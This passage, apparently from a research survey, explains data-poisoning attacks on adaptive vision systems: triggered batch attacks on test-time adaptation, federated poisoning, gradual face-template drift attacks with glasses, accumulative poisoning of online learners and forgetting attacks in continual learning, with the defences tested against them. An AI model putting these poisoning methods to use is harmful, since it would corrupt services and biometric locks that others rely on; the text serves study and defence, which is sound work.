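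Restoration gives each parameter a 1% chance of being reset to its original value after each batch. Once an attack stops, about half of the affected parameters have been reset after 69 batches. Restoration helped when used alone but gave no further benefit when added to all the other defences together.

Training on altered copies made the resubmission attack work, even though altered copies look like the best protection in the table. In the tests by Hoang and colleagues, stronger alterations did more harm. A defence that works against altered pictures may therefore let an attacker succeed with unaltered ones.

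None of this protects the batch averages directly. To do that, Wu and colleagues blended them with the averages from training. In the example with twenty customers, giving the training averages 60% of the weight brings the mean down from 1 to 0.4 and the standard deviation from 4.47 to 2.93. An honest customer's 0.5 then becomes 0.03, which is much too small but still positive. On ImageNet-C, combining this blend with a model trained on adversarially altered pictures cut the attack's success rate to about 20% when 20 of 200 pictures were malicious. Attacks with more malicious pictures could still succeed. Methods that adapt to each picture separately avoid the problem, but Wu and colleagues note that these methods usually perform worse.

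### Pictures with a trigger

An operator may notice an attack on a whole class of pictures because the service suddenly returns one label far too often. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) presents an attack that affects only pictures with a trigger, a visual pattern chosen by the attacker. The trigger could be a sticker on an object that other people photograph, so the attacker never handles the victims' pictures.

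Suppose the correct label of a typical picture leads the attacker's label by 5 points. The trigger reduces the lead by 3, and the attacker's other pictures in the batch shift the shared averages so that every picture's lead falls by 3. Either change alone leaves the correct label ahead by 2, but together they put the attacker's label ahead by 1. Pictures without the trigger would also change label if their lead were less than 3, so the attacker wants a shift that affects triggered pictures as much as possible and other pictures as little as possible. Nguyen and Nguyen search for such a shift by simulating many mixed batches on the published starting model.

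The attack was tested on five adaptation methods, with each pixel value changed by at most 16 out of 255. On CIFAR-10-C, the model gave the attacker's label to 90% to 96% of pictures with a faint wave pattern and 79% to 93% of those with patches in the corners. On ImageNet-C, the rates were 95% to 97% and 88% to 92%. Without the attack, less than 4% of pictures with either trigger got that label. The overall mix of labels stayed close to normal. However, the attack did disturb how consistent the model's predictions were across altered copies of the same picture, by an amount between those of two older attacks, so an operator who checked this might notice.

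The attacker must know the starting model and, in the main tests, supply half of every batch, but doesn't know the adaptation method or see anyone else's pictures. Nguyen and Nguyen took the half share from Su and colleagues, whose conditions forbid taking over the stream but evidently allow an attacker to supply half of it. Few customers of a busy service could send that much. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the share varied evenly between 10% and 50% from batch to batch, and about 38% when it was usually near 10%. Victims' pictures must also arrive in the same batch as the attacker's.

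The table gives the success rate in per cent on CIFAR-10-C under several defences. The first three rows are averages over the five adaptation methods.

| Defence | Wave pattern | Corner patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 84 |
| Medians instead of batch means | 80 | 77 |
| Removing the trigger from pictures | not tested | 56 |
| CoTTA | 14 | 13 |
| CoTTA, with blurring, cropping and flipping by the attacker | 41 | 42 |

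In the example with twenty customers, a median would ignore the single value of 20, but it gives much less protection when half of the values are the attacker's. A confidence threshold doesn't help, because the attacker's pictures get more confident predictions than ordinary ones. EATA, which has such a threshold, still let the wave pattern through in 90% of cases.

CoTTA's averaging over time is again the strongest defence, although CoTTA also restores parameters and uses altered copies of its inputs, so the averaging may not explain all of the protection. The attackers recovered more than a third of the attack's lost effectiveness by blurring, cropping and flipping their own images. They hadn't otherwise designed the attack for CoTTA, so one that was might do better.

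### Spreading from one device to another

Customers can affect each other even when their pictures never share a batch. In federated learning, each device trains its own copy of a model and sends only the parameter changes to a server, which combines them and sends the result back. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) studied devices that adapt to their own unlabelled pictures and share the updates this way. Five of the ten devices were malicious, and half the pictures in their batches were poisoned.

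With TENT and simple averaging by the server, accuracy on the honest devices fell from 81.2% to 78.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 68.1% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100-C. Accuracy fell further with CoTTA, from 81.6% to 74.8% and from 65.9% to 50.7%, which Iftee and colleagues attribute to CoTTA updating more parameters. A method that resists poisoning on one shared server may therefore be a poor choice for devices that exchange their updates.

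In the same CIFAR-100-C test, honest devices that used TENT without sharing anything reached 67.2% accuracy, and a frozen model reached 53.2%. Honest devices lost nearly all the benefit of adapting when they shared with the attackers.

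## Face recognition that updates its stored template

In many face-recognition systems, each update changes only one person's stored template, so the attacker has to choose a victim. The usual goal is to make the system accept the attacker's face as the victim's. By contrast, an attack on a model that adapts to shared batches can affect any customer whose picture arrives at the same time.

The template holds the embeddings of the user's enrolment photographs, or their average, and the system accepts any face whose embedding is within a set distance, r, of the template. *Adaptive Biometric Systems*, a review of the field, explains that recognition tends to get worse as people age and conditions change, so some systems keep adding new images of the user.

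According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Face ID, which unlocks iPhones, may keep the embedding from a successful match and use it for a limited number of further matches. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user then enters the passcode, Face ID takes another capture and adds its embedding to the stored data, again for a limited time. Apple's fingerprint sensor also adds to its stored fingerprint map with use.

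Researchers are still proposing such designs. Huang and Xiang (2026), in *Let the Gallery Learn Itself*, describe a system for roadside cameras, which often capture cyclists from the side. It permanently keeps the embedding of the enrolment photograph, stores up to 30 more from later sightings, and compares each new face with the closest one. It identified 94.5% of faces turned 45 degrees away when it had four stored samples, compared with 71.2% when it had one. They report no test with an attacker.

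### Many small steps

Updating creates a weakness because the system compares each new face with a template that earlier faces have already changed. If an attacker submits an altered face just similar enough to the victim's to pass, the system blends it into the template, which shifts slightly towards the attacker's face. The next altered face can then look a little more like the attacker and still pass.

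*A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain* (2023) calls the general idea a "frog-boiling" attack, after the story that a frog will jump out of hot water but stay in water that heats up slowly. The attacker never crosses the threshold that would trigger a rejection.

Poisoning the template can be useful even to an attacker who can already pass as the victim, because altering a face takes work and each attempt risks discovery. After a successful poisoning attack, the attacker can pass as the victim without a disguise until the template changes.

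### How fast the template moves

Suppose the template is an average, and the system updates it after every accepted photograph:

new template = old template + w × (new embedding − old template)

Here w is the weight of the new photograph. The attacker gains most by placing each input in the direction of their own face, at the maximum distance r that the system allows. This moves the template by w × r each time.

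With a fixed weight of 0.1, ten inputs move the template by r and 90 move it by 9r. If the system instead averages all the photographs it has ever accepted, starting with 10, the first attack input has a weight of 1/11, the second 1/12, and so on:

movement after i inputs = r × (1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/(10 + i))

| Attack inputs | Growing average | Fixed weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25r | 0.3r |
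| 10 | 0.67r | 1r |
| 90 | 2.26r | 9r |

The growing average slows down so much that moving it 9r would take more than 80,000 inputs. But an attacker whose face lies 1.5r from the template has to move it only 0.5r to be accepted, which takes five inputs with the fixed weight and seven with the growing average. The growing average also hardly follows the user's ageing after 1,000 accepted photographs, because each new one then counts for about 0.1%.

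So far the attacker has supplied every input. If the attacker sends only a share v of them, the user's own photographs pull the template back. Once the template has moved a distance d from the user's typical face, an attack input moves it forward by w × r, and an honest one moves it back by w × d on average. The two balance when v × r = (1 − v) × d, so the template settles at

d = v × r / (1 − v)

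For v = 5% this is about 0.05r, and for v = 50% it is r. The weight cancels out, so it affects how quickly the template settles but not where. With a weight of 0.1 and a share of 5%, the template covers half the remaining distance every seven inputs, so the attacker soon gains nothing by continuing. The attacker whose face is 1.5r away would have to supply a third of all accepted inputs.

That limit holds on average, when attack inputs are mixed with genuine ones. An attacker who had the victim's phone for an evening could send ten inputs in a row and move the template by r, even if those ten were a tiny share of the year's inputs. A smaller weight reduces this risk, but it also makes the template adapt more slowly to changes in the user's face.

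The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows the template at every step and can produce a face whose embedding lands exactly where they want it. Real attackers can't, so the speeds are upper limits. But it also assumes that the system always accepts the user's own photographs and that these stay centred on the original template. Once the template has drifted, the system may start rejecting the user's photographs, which then no longer pull the template back. The calculation applies only to templates that are averages, not to networks that keep training on new data.

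### Limits proved for web traffic

These results come from network security. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that averages the normal requests to a web server and rejects any request more than r from the average. They proved that the attacker does best by placing every input at the edge of the accepted region, on the line towards the target. For an average that starts with n points, i attack inputs move it at most

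r × ln(1 + i/n) if it keeps growing, and r × i/n if n stays fixed

With n = 10, the first formula gives 0.69r for ten inputs and 2.30r for 90, slightly above the exact sums. If each update discards a random old point, the attack moves at the same average speed as with the fixed weight. In simulations with many dimensions, it moved faster when each update instead discarded the old point most similar to the new one.

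Kloft and Laskov also derived the limit for an attacker with a share v of the traffic, then dropped the assumption that the detector always accepts honest inputs. In this version, the operator monitors how many honest requests the detector rejects. If the rate exceeds α, the operator restores a saved average and stops the updates. The template, or here the average, can then move on average by at most

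r × (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

With v = 5% and α = 0.5%, allowing for rejected honest requests raises the limit only slightly, from 0.053r to 0.058r, as long as someone is monitoring the system.

The theory was tested on 2,950 recorded web requests and 20 types of real attack. The malicious requests lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the accepted region, so the attacker needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For one attack the formula gave 15.2%, and in simulation that attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

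A face that lies 0.5r outside the region needs a much larger share, but an attacker may find that share easier to supply on a phone than on a popular website. The website gets a constant stream of honest requests, while one person's phone might be unlocked a few dozen times a day and not at all at night.

### The first attacks on face templates

In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) applied this analysis to faces. They photographed 40 people, averaged ten images of each to make a template, and simulated an attack for all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the system. The fake faces could in principle be printed on paper.

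With a fixed weight of 0.1, after five fake faces the system accepted the attacker's real face 10% to 20% of the time, up from about 1%. After ten, the rate was close to 50% for most victims. Replacing the template completely usually took 10 to 20 inputs, as the formula predicts for faces one to two update distances apart. Replacing it took many more with the growing average. Starting from five images instead of ten halved the number of inputs in both cases.

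The first five inputs barely affected the victims' access, but after ten the system often rejected them, which might lead them to complain or enrol again. The recognition method was old and weak even then, and before any attack it rejected several users more than half the time. Biggio and colleagues had also set a stricter threshold for updates than for access. This didn't stop the attack, but for most users it was so strict that no genuine photograph ever updated the template.

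Biggio, Didaci and colleagues reported in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (2013) that the attack also worked against systems that store several templates per person, against other matching methods, and when the attacker knew less.

### Biometric Backdoors

*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) tested a more realistic attacker against modern neural networks. The attacker has one photograph of the victim, doesn't know the stored template, and can't feed image files into the system. They can only stand in front of the camera wearing glasses with coloured frames, which they change between attempts. A device may lock after several rejections. Face ID, for example, asks for a PIN after five failed attempts.

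The attacker first works out the colours of the glasses frames on their own computer and rehearses on other people's photographs to learn how far each step can go. Inputs chosen using these rehearsals passed at least 79% of the time. These results come from simulations that placed the frames on photographs of 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim, so they leave out much of what could go wrong with printed glasses in front of a real camera.

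The experiments combined three networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50) with several ways of comparing a face with ten enrolled photographs. The system added every accepted face to the template and never removed any. An attack counted as successful if the system then accepted at least half of the photographs showing the attacker without glasses. The table gives the success rate in per cent when the attacker knew the network, with ranges covering the three networks.

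| What the system compares a new face with | After 1 input | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all stored images | 1–4 | 9–20 | 77–97 |
| Average that favours recent images | 6–12 | 55–86 | 95–100 |
| Closest stored image | 38–61 | 93–98 | 95–100 |
| Learned boundary around the stored images | 6–9 | 35–54 | 81–94 |

The first row fits the derivation. FaceNet's embeddings have length 1, so two unrelated faces, whose embeddings are nearly perpendicular, lie about 1.41 apart. The system's threshold r was 0.959, so the attacker starts roughly 1.5r from the template. A growing average that starts with ten images needs at least seven inputs to cover the extra 0.5r, and three inputs can cover at most half of that distance.

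Comparing with the closest stored image removes this slowing effect, because a new image counts fully as soon as the system stores it. In the best case, an attacker up to 2r away can get one face accepted halfway between the two people, which is close enough to the attacker's own face for that to be accepted next. Huang and Xiang's roadside system also uses the closest stored image. Keeping the enrolment photograph protects the user from being locked out but doesn't stop the attacker from being accepted. The limit of 30 samples wouldn't necessarily push out the attacker's images either, since Huang and Xiang expect a person's collection to stop growing after 5 to 10 matches.

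In tests by Lovisotto and colleagues, the attack had little noticeable effect on victims. Their own photographs stayed in the template, and the system wrongly rejected them at nearly the same rate as before.

Not knowing the network was a much greater obstacle. When the researchers computed the glasses on one network and tried them on another, 5% to 30% of attacks succeeded after ten inputs, compared with 77% to 100% when the networks were the same. Success rates were 9% to 27% even between two copies of FaceNet that differed only in their training data. Nearly all the failures happened because the system never accepted the altered faces, and very few because the attacker ran out of inputs. These rates may still overstate the attacker's chances, because in every case the attacker had rehearsed on the system under attack.

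The study doesn't give a success rate for phones on sale. Lovisotto and colleagues chose a template that keeps every embedding added to it because they considered this similar to Face ID, but Apple currently says that new embeddings expire after a limited number of matches. Face ID also uses depth and infrared images and a separate network to detect masks and photographs.

### Detecting a template that moves one way

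An operator could stop the drift by rejecting any series of updates that moves the template outside a fixed region, as Biggio and colleagues suggested in other work. Lovisotto and colleagues object that genuine changes in a person's appearance can also move a template a long way. For example, photographs of a man with a beard lie close together but some distance from photographs of him without one.

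Their own detector computes the vector from the user's average embedding to each new embedding, then takes its cosine similarity with the previous vector. Poisoned inputs all move the average towards the attacker, so their vectors point in similar directions. In two dimensions, for example, two poisoned inputs might point at 20 and 25 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.996, while two honest photographs at 20 and 130 degrees give −0.34. If the cosine is too high, the system removes the images.

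With the average-based comparison, the detector caught over 99% of attacks at the second input, when the system accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised photographs. It also flagged about 5% to 8% of honest updates. The rate rose to 11% to 15% for users in glasses or sunglasses, because glasses shift every photograph in a similar direction. A false alarm doesn't lock the user out, but it discards the kind of consistent change in appearance that updating is meant to follow. The researchers had grouped the honest photographs by age, pose, beard or glasses, which made the test hard, so ordinary use might cause fewer false alarms.

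The detector needs two updates before it can make a comparison. That is often too late in systems that match a face against the closest stored image, where 38% to 61% of attacks had succeeded after the first update. The detector also compares only consecutive updates, and the researchers didn't test an attacker who lets the victim's own unlocks occur between malicious updates.

### Newer tests

The same gradual attack has since worked on software that identifies a satellite's transmitter by tiny irregularities in its signal (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025, *SATversary*). The software stores an example message for each transmitter and replaces it with an accepted message that differs enough from it. Each replacement therefore gives the new message a weight of 1, the fastest case in the derivation.

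Smailes and colleagues used the network's weights to compute short sequences of messages that moved the stored example from one transmitter to another without a single rejection. They also tried to end with an example that matched both transmitters, so that the real satellite would keep working and nobody would investigate. This failed when the acceptance threshold was below about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single stored example can accept two senders only if they lie within twice the acceptance radius of each other, so with a strict threshold the attacker has to shut out the real satellite. The researchers ran the attack on recorded data and assumed that the attacker could get the messages into the system.

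Other recent work helps an attacker who doesn't know the template. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, recovered face templates using only the system's yes-or-no answers, given enough injected inputs. Faces generated from these templates passed more than 98% of the time. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) reduces the number of answers required, but still assumes that the attacker has the system's exact network. In Lovisotto and colleagues' tests, not knowing the network hindered the attacker much more than not knowing the template.

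Smailes and colleagues suggest taking control of the timing away from the attacker, either by updating only when an operator decides or by using a random recent message. If one in 20 recent messages is the attacker's, the system has a 5% chance of picking it, and the attacker has to keep sending messages over a long period. Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login, asks for the PIN or password before it updates a template. That stops an attacker who doesn't know either of them, but users have to enter one again whenever their appearance changes enough to need an update.

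## Image classifiers trained on a stream of incoming data

Some image classifiers keep training the whole network on the pictures they receive, using labels from users or staff. A poisoned picture can then change any of the network's parameters, and so the answers everyone gets, until later training undoes the damage. A template update in a face-recognition system, by contrast, changes only the numbers stored for one person.

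### What one batch can do

The usual method is online gradient descent, which applies the ordinary training step to each batch of labelled pictures as it arrives:

new parameters = old parameters − β × g(batch)

Here g(batch) is the gradient of the error on the batch, this time with one number per parameter instead of one per pixel value, and β is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

Each update also changes the error on everybody else's pictures. For small steps the change is about

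change in error on ordinary pictures ≈ −β × g(ordinary) · g(batch)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. Take a model with two parameters and a learning rate of 0.1. If the gradient is (2, 1) for ordinary pictures and (1, 2) for an honest batch, the product is 4 and the error falls by 0.4. A poisoned batch with the gradient (−1, −1) gives a product of −3, and the error rises by 0.3.

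Small pixel changes have a limited effect on the direction of a batch's gradient, so each poisoned batch does little harm. Accuracy declines gradually, and an operator who monitors it can stop the training.

### Preparing the model before the damage

Both gradients in the product depend on the model's current parameters. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used this to evade accuracy monitoring. Their attacker first feeds the model many slightly altered batches, in what they call the accumulative phase. These batches barely change accuracy but move the parameters to a point where one more batch, the trigger, does great harm.

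In symbols, the attacker chooses the altered batches and the trigger to

minimise g(V; θ′) · g(B; θ′), while keeping L(V; θ′) ≤ L(V; θ) + γ

V is a set of ordinary pictures that the attacker holds, B is the trigger and L is the error. θ′ is the model's parameters after the accumulative phase, and θ is the parameters it would otherwise have had. γ is the rise in error that the attacker expects the operator to tolerate.

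In the two-parameter example, suppose the accumulative phase leaves the error unchanged but changes the gradients to (5, −4) for ordinary pictures and (1, 6) for the trigger. Their dot product is 5 − 24 = −19, so a single update raises the error by about 1.9. The trigger can even be an unaltered batch.

To move the model there, the attacker alters each batch so that its gradient aligns as closely as possible with the sum of two directions, balanced by a weight λ. The first is the gradient of the unaltered batch, which keeps the model learning and its accuracy steady. The second is the direction that lowers the product in the formula.

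Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images until it reached 83.4% accuracy, then simulated the attack. They stopped the accumulative phase if accuracy fell below about 80%. When the attacker altered the trigger, the perturbation budget was 16 out of 255.

| What the attacker alters | Accuracy before the last batch | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.4 | 84.1 |
| The last batch only | 83.4 | 80.9 |
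| Earlier batches only | 80.9 | 76.9 |
| Earlier batches and the last one | 80.0 | 71.1 |

The prepared trigger lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with 2.5 for a single poisoned batch. But the accumulative phase had already lowered it by about 3 points, so an operator with a tight limit on accuracy loss might have noticed. A stronger version of the attack reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 69.1%, but it also raised the training software's momentum setting, which someone who only supplies images can't normally change.

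The paper's most striking result, a fall in accuracy from 82.1% to 27.7% in one update, comes from simulated federated learning. In that setting, a malicious device can send almost any numbers as its parameter changes, so the server usually limits the length of each change, a defence called gradient clipping. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy after the last update, both for a single poisoned update scaled up by a factor of 50 and for 1,000 accumulative updates followed by an ordinary one.

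| Longest change the server accepts | Single poisoned update | Accumulative phase, then an ordinary update |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.2 | 21.7 |
| 10 | 72.1 | 27.7 |
| 1 | 83.1 | 69.5 |
| 0.1 | 83.7 | 81.0 |

Without a limit on the length of each update, one poisoned update ruins the model and the attacker doesn't need to prepare. Clipping sets such a limit, but preparation helps the attacker get past it, because many short changes can add up to what one long change would have done. The strictest limit stopped most of the damage on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy under a similar limit was 98.3% after a single poisoned update but only 51.3% after an accumulative phase of 200 updates. Clipping also shortens honest updates, and Pang and colleagues found that training then took longer to reach the same accuracy.

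The attacker in these tests has far more access than a customer. They know the parameters after every update, can alter pictures before they are used for training, and choose the trigger before the accumulative phase begins. Federated learning makes the parameters easy to get, because the server sends the model to every device. In the CIFAR-10 simulation of federated learning, poisoned data made up only 4.8% of everything the model had trained on, but all of the data that arrived during the accumulative phase. In the online-learning tests, the last batch lowered accuracy by 6.2 points when a tenth of each batch was altered, and by 12.0 points when every picture was altered.

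### Asking an older copy of the model

In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to correct poisoned pictures without also adjusting clean ones. Adversarial training, a common alternative to clipping, adjusts both, which lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

One defence keeps a copy of the model from earlier in training and compares its answer to each new picture with the current model's. An attacker computes the altered pixels of a poisoned picture for the current parameters, so the older copy reacts to them differently. The two copies also disagree more on clean pictures as the older copy ages, but on CIFAR-10 the disagreement grew faster for poisoned ones. It also grew faster for poisoned pictures than for photographs of house numbers, which the classifier had never trained on, so the measure does more than flag unfamiliar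 pictures. The service then adjusts only the suspicious pictures before training on them.

Checking a model against an older copy of itself requires storing that copy, which must date from before the attack, and doing extra computation for each picture. An attacker who also had the older copy could in principle look for pixel changes that affect both copies in the same way.

### Early or late in the stream

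An attacker who can alter only a few examples has to choose which ones in the stream to alter. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied this choice in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, using linear classifiers that sort examples into two classes, such as sandals and boots. Each classifier trained on a stream of 400 examples, one at a time. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance, including its order, and could change the chosen examples to any values in the valid input range.

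The best time to insert poisoned examples depends on the learning rate. Training methods commonly shrink all the parameters slightly at each update, so an example's contribution fades. With a constant learning rate of 0.005 and the shrinkage Wang and Chaudhuri used, each update removes 0.2% of the earlier contributions, and by the end of the stream the first example counts about 45% as much as the last. If the learning rate instead falls in proportion to 1/t, the first example gets a step 400 times as long as the last and still counts about 230 times as much after shrinkage. These figures don't account for later clean examples correcting earlier mistakes, which favours late poisoning.

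Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks searched for the best positions in the stream for poisoned examples. The table shows where most of those examples ended up, both for an attacker who cares only about the final classifier and for one who wants to harm every classifier along the way.

| Learning rate | Final classifier matters | Every classifier matters |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start, or spread out |
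| Falls slowly, as 1/√t | End | Start, or spread out |
| Falls fast, as 1/t | Start | Start |

When the attacker aimed to harm every classifier, the most effective attack overall changed examples at regular intervals along the stream, so that the unchanged ones didn't repair the damage. In some settings, also changing a block of examples at the start worked best. Attacks that used the order of the stream did more harm than one that ignored it.

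The fast-falling learning rate was the most vulnerable setting. A service that learns quickly at first and then hardly at all depends heavily on its earliest examples, so if an attacker poisons those, later data does little to correct the damage. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest using the average of all the classifiers from the second half of the stream so far, which would limit the influence of any small group of examples, but they didn't test it. This average would be slow to reflect real changes in the data, because after 1,000 updates it would still include a classifier from 500 updates earlier.

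### Learning one task after another

The streams described so far contained the same kinds of pictures throughout. In continual learning, a model learns different tasks in sequence, for example ten animal classes this month and ten vehicle classes the next, and the service often can't keep the old pictures. Training on vehicles then overwrites what the model learned about animals, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

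A single parameter shows the difficulty. Suppose its best value is 0 for the old task and 10 for the new one. Training on the new task alone moves it to 10, and the old task suffers. Many methods therefore add a penalty for moving away from the old value. With a penalty of strength H, the parameter settles at

new value = (value the new data favour + H × old value) / (1 + H)

which is 5 for H = 1 and 2 for H = 4. A strong penalty protects old knowledge but slows new learning. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, is a well-known method of this type, with a higher penalty on the parameters that earlier tasks depend on most. Other methods store some old pictures and mix them into later training, or give each task its own part of the network.

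### Making a model forget

BrainWash (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) poisons the training images for one task so that learning it makes the model forget as much as possible of what it learned from earlier tasks. The attacker has the model and the data for the coming task, but has no images from earlier tasks and doesn't know which method the service uses to limit forgetting.

The attacker first reconstructs stand-ins for the old pictures. Starting from an arbitrary image, they adjust the pixels until the model confidently assigns it to an old class, while keeping the image smooth and its internal statistics close to the averages stored in the model's normalisation layers. They then simulate one training step on the new task's pictures, measure how much it raises the error on the stand-ins, and alter the new pictures to raise that error further. On CIFAR-100, forgetting was 28.8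 points with the stand-ins and 28.2 with the real old pictures, so discarding old data did not protect the service in this test.

Forgetting here is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, measured from the accuracy just after the model learned each one. If accuracy on two tasks fell from 80% to 60% and from 70% to 65%, forgetting would be (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5 points. The table gives results for EWC on miniImageNet, whose 100 classes are split into ten tasks. The "cautious" attack also tries to keep accuracy on the newest task high, in case the operator checks it, while the "reckless" attack does not.

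| Change to the last task's pictures | Forgetting, in points | Accuracy on the last task, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 56.8 |
| Random noise, up to 26 out of 255 | 1.5 | 64.2 |
| Cautious attack, up to 26 | 15.0 | 42.5 |
| Reckless attack, up to 26 | 23.1 | 28.3 |
| Random noise, up to 77 | 14.6 | 58.0 |
| Cautious attack, up to 77 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
| Reckless attack, up to 77 | 34.4 | 22.5 |

Random noise at a budget of 77 caused as much forgetting as the cautious attack did at 26, but noise that strong is easy to see. At a budget of 26, the attack clearly caused more forgetting than noise did. It still lowered accuracy on the last task by 14 points, but an operator who has never trained on that task can't be sure what accuracy to expect and might not notice the drop.

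On CIFAR-100 with a budget of 26, the reckless attack raised forgetting from 0.1 to 4.4 points for the most resistant of five methods and from 6.0 to 14.5 for the least resistant. Abbasi and colleagues tested a stronger penalty in EWC as a defence, since a model that changes less forgets less. It weakened the attack only slightly and greatly reduced the model's overall accuracy, because the model could no longer learn new tasks well.

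### Poison from a supplier who sees nothing else

An attacker may only need to supply the images for one task, without ever seeing the model or any other task. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*. Such an attacker can't compute a perturbation, so they apply an ordinary corruption, such as blur, and leave the labels correct.

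The researchers split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the third. They used Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains the model to keep giving its old outputs while it learns new classes. The table gives accuracy at the end of the sequence, alongside the accuracy of a model trained on all the tasks at once.

| Training | Poison | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks |
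|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | None | 50.2 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| One task at a time | Both classes blurred | 39.9 | 59.1 | 65.4 |
| One task at a time | One class blurred | 41.9 | 43.8 | 50.2 |
| All tasks together | None | 93.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
| All tasks together | Both classes blurred | 0.1 | 94.1 | 93.1 |
| All tasks together | One class blurred | 46.2 | 93.8 | 92.7 |

When the model trained on all the tasks together, the poison hurt only the task that contained it. When the model trained on the tasks one after another, the poison also hurt the other tasks, and blurring one of the poisoned task's two classes hurt them more than blurring both. With only one class blurred, the model can tell the two apart by sharpness alone, and Pawlak and colleagues suspect that learning this shortcut also harms the model's later learning.

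The word "devastating" fits some of the results better than others. With EWC, blurring one class lowered overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 18.2% to 14.8%, but EWC had learned little in that test even without poison. The attacker also has to corrupt nearly every picture in the affected classes. On CIFAR-100, corrupting 80% of them did much less harm than corrupting all.

Adjusting the protection against forgetting shifted the harm between tasks without removing it. On CIFAR-100, strengthening it tenfold reduced the loss on later tasks from 12.6 points to 7.4 but raised the loss on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1. Storing 2,000 old pictures and mixing them into training removed the harm to other tasks but not to the poisoned task. The researchers warn that the stored pictures in this test were guaranteed to be clean, which a real service can't assume if several of its suppliers are dishonest.

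In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) describe attacks designed to keep a model from learning later tasks. In the simplest, someone labels handwritten 2s as 9s before the real 9s arrive, so the model has to learn one label for two different shapes. Another alters pictures so that learning them would require a large change to the parameters, which the protection against forgetting resists. They report that such attacks can block new learning even in methods that store old pictures or add new parts to the network. The label attack needs no access to the model, but the attacks that compute pixel changes need access to the model and knowledge of the learning method.

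Pawlak and colleagues' own defence saves a copy of the model before each task and restores it if the task looks poisoned. The check adds up how much the network's internal values change in each layer during the task and compares the total with a limit taken from an early task that the operator trusts. One setting caught 70% of tasks with half their classes corrupted and wrongly rejected 2.2% of clean tasks. A stricter setting caught 80% but rejected 20% of clean tasks. In a stream of 100 tasks, eight of them poisoned, the stricter setting would catch about one more attack but reject about 16 more clean tasks, from which the model would learn nothing.

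### A game between attacker and learner

How well any penalty can do is the subject of Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. They treat the stream as a game played once per task. The attacker picks an alteration η to the task's data, and the learner picks the penalty strength H:

minimise over H, maximise over η: R(model), with the average of ‖η‖² at most M

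R, the excess risk, is how much worse the model does on all tasks so far than the best possible single model. M limits the size of each attack. The question is whether R shrinks to zero as the number of tasks, T, grows.

Hu and Duan classify attacks in three ways. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks, K, grows in proportion to T, and infrequent if K stays fixed. It is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if M grows more slowly. It is shifted if the alterations push the data in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if they average out to zero.

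| Poisoned tasks | Size of each attack | Direction | What Hu and Duan prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No penalty guarantees convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No penalty guarantees convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Convergence, if the learner checks tasks and discards suspicious ones |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Convergence, faster with a specially designed penalty |

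One parameter is enough to prove the negative results. Suppose its true value is 10 and the attacker shifts every task's data by 2, so that each task's optimum is 12. With H = 1, the parameter moves halfway to 12 on each task, from 10 to 11, 11.5 and 11.75, and approaches 12. An attacker can gradually shift a face template in much the same way. Other penalties change the speed but not the endpoint, unless they grow fast enough to stop the drift. A penalty that does so also stops the parameter from correcting an accidental error in its starting value.

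If the alterations average to zero, the learner can average them out. After T tasks, the remaining squared error is at least about M/T, so with M = 100 it can fall to 1 after 100 tasks and to 0.01 after 10,000. If M grows in proportion to T, this lower bound does not shrink.

### Two defences and their price

When attacks are infrequent, the learner has to detect which tasks are poisoned. A large update isn't enough evidence, because a clean task also causes a large update when it corrects damage from an earlier attack. Hu and Duan therefore compare two successive updates in a way that cancels out the model's earlier state.

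In the one-parameter example with H = 1, an undamaged model at 0 and a damaged one at 100 both receive two honest tasks that favour 10. The updates are 5 and 2.5 for the undamaged model, and −45 and −22.5 for the damaged one. In both cases the second update is half the first, so subtracting half the first update from the second gives a score of 0. If the second task is poisoned and favours 30, the undamaged model's updates are 5 and 12.5, and the score is 10. Two neighbouring tasks with the same shift would also score 0 here, so the check suits rare attacks.

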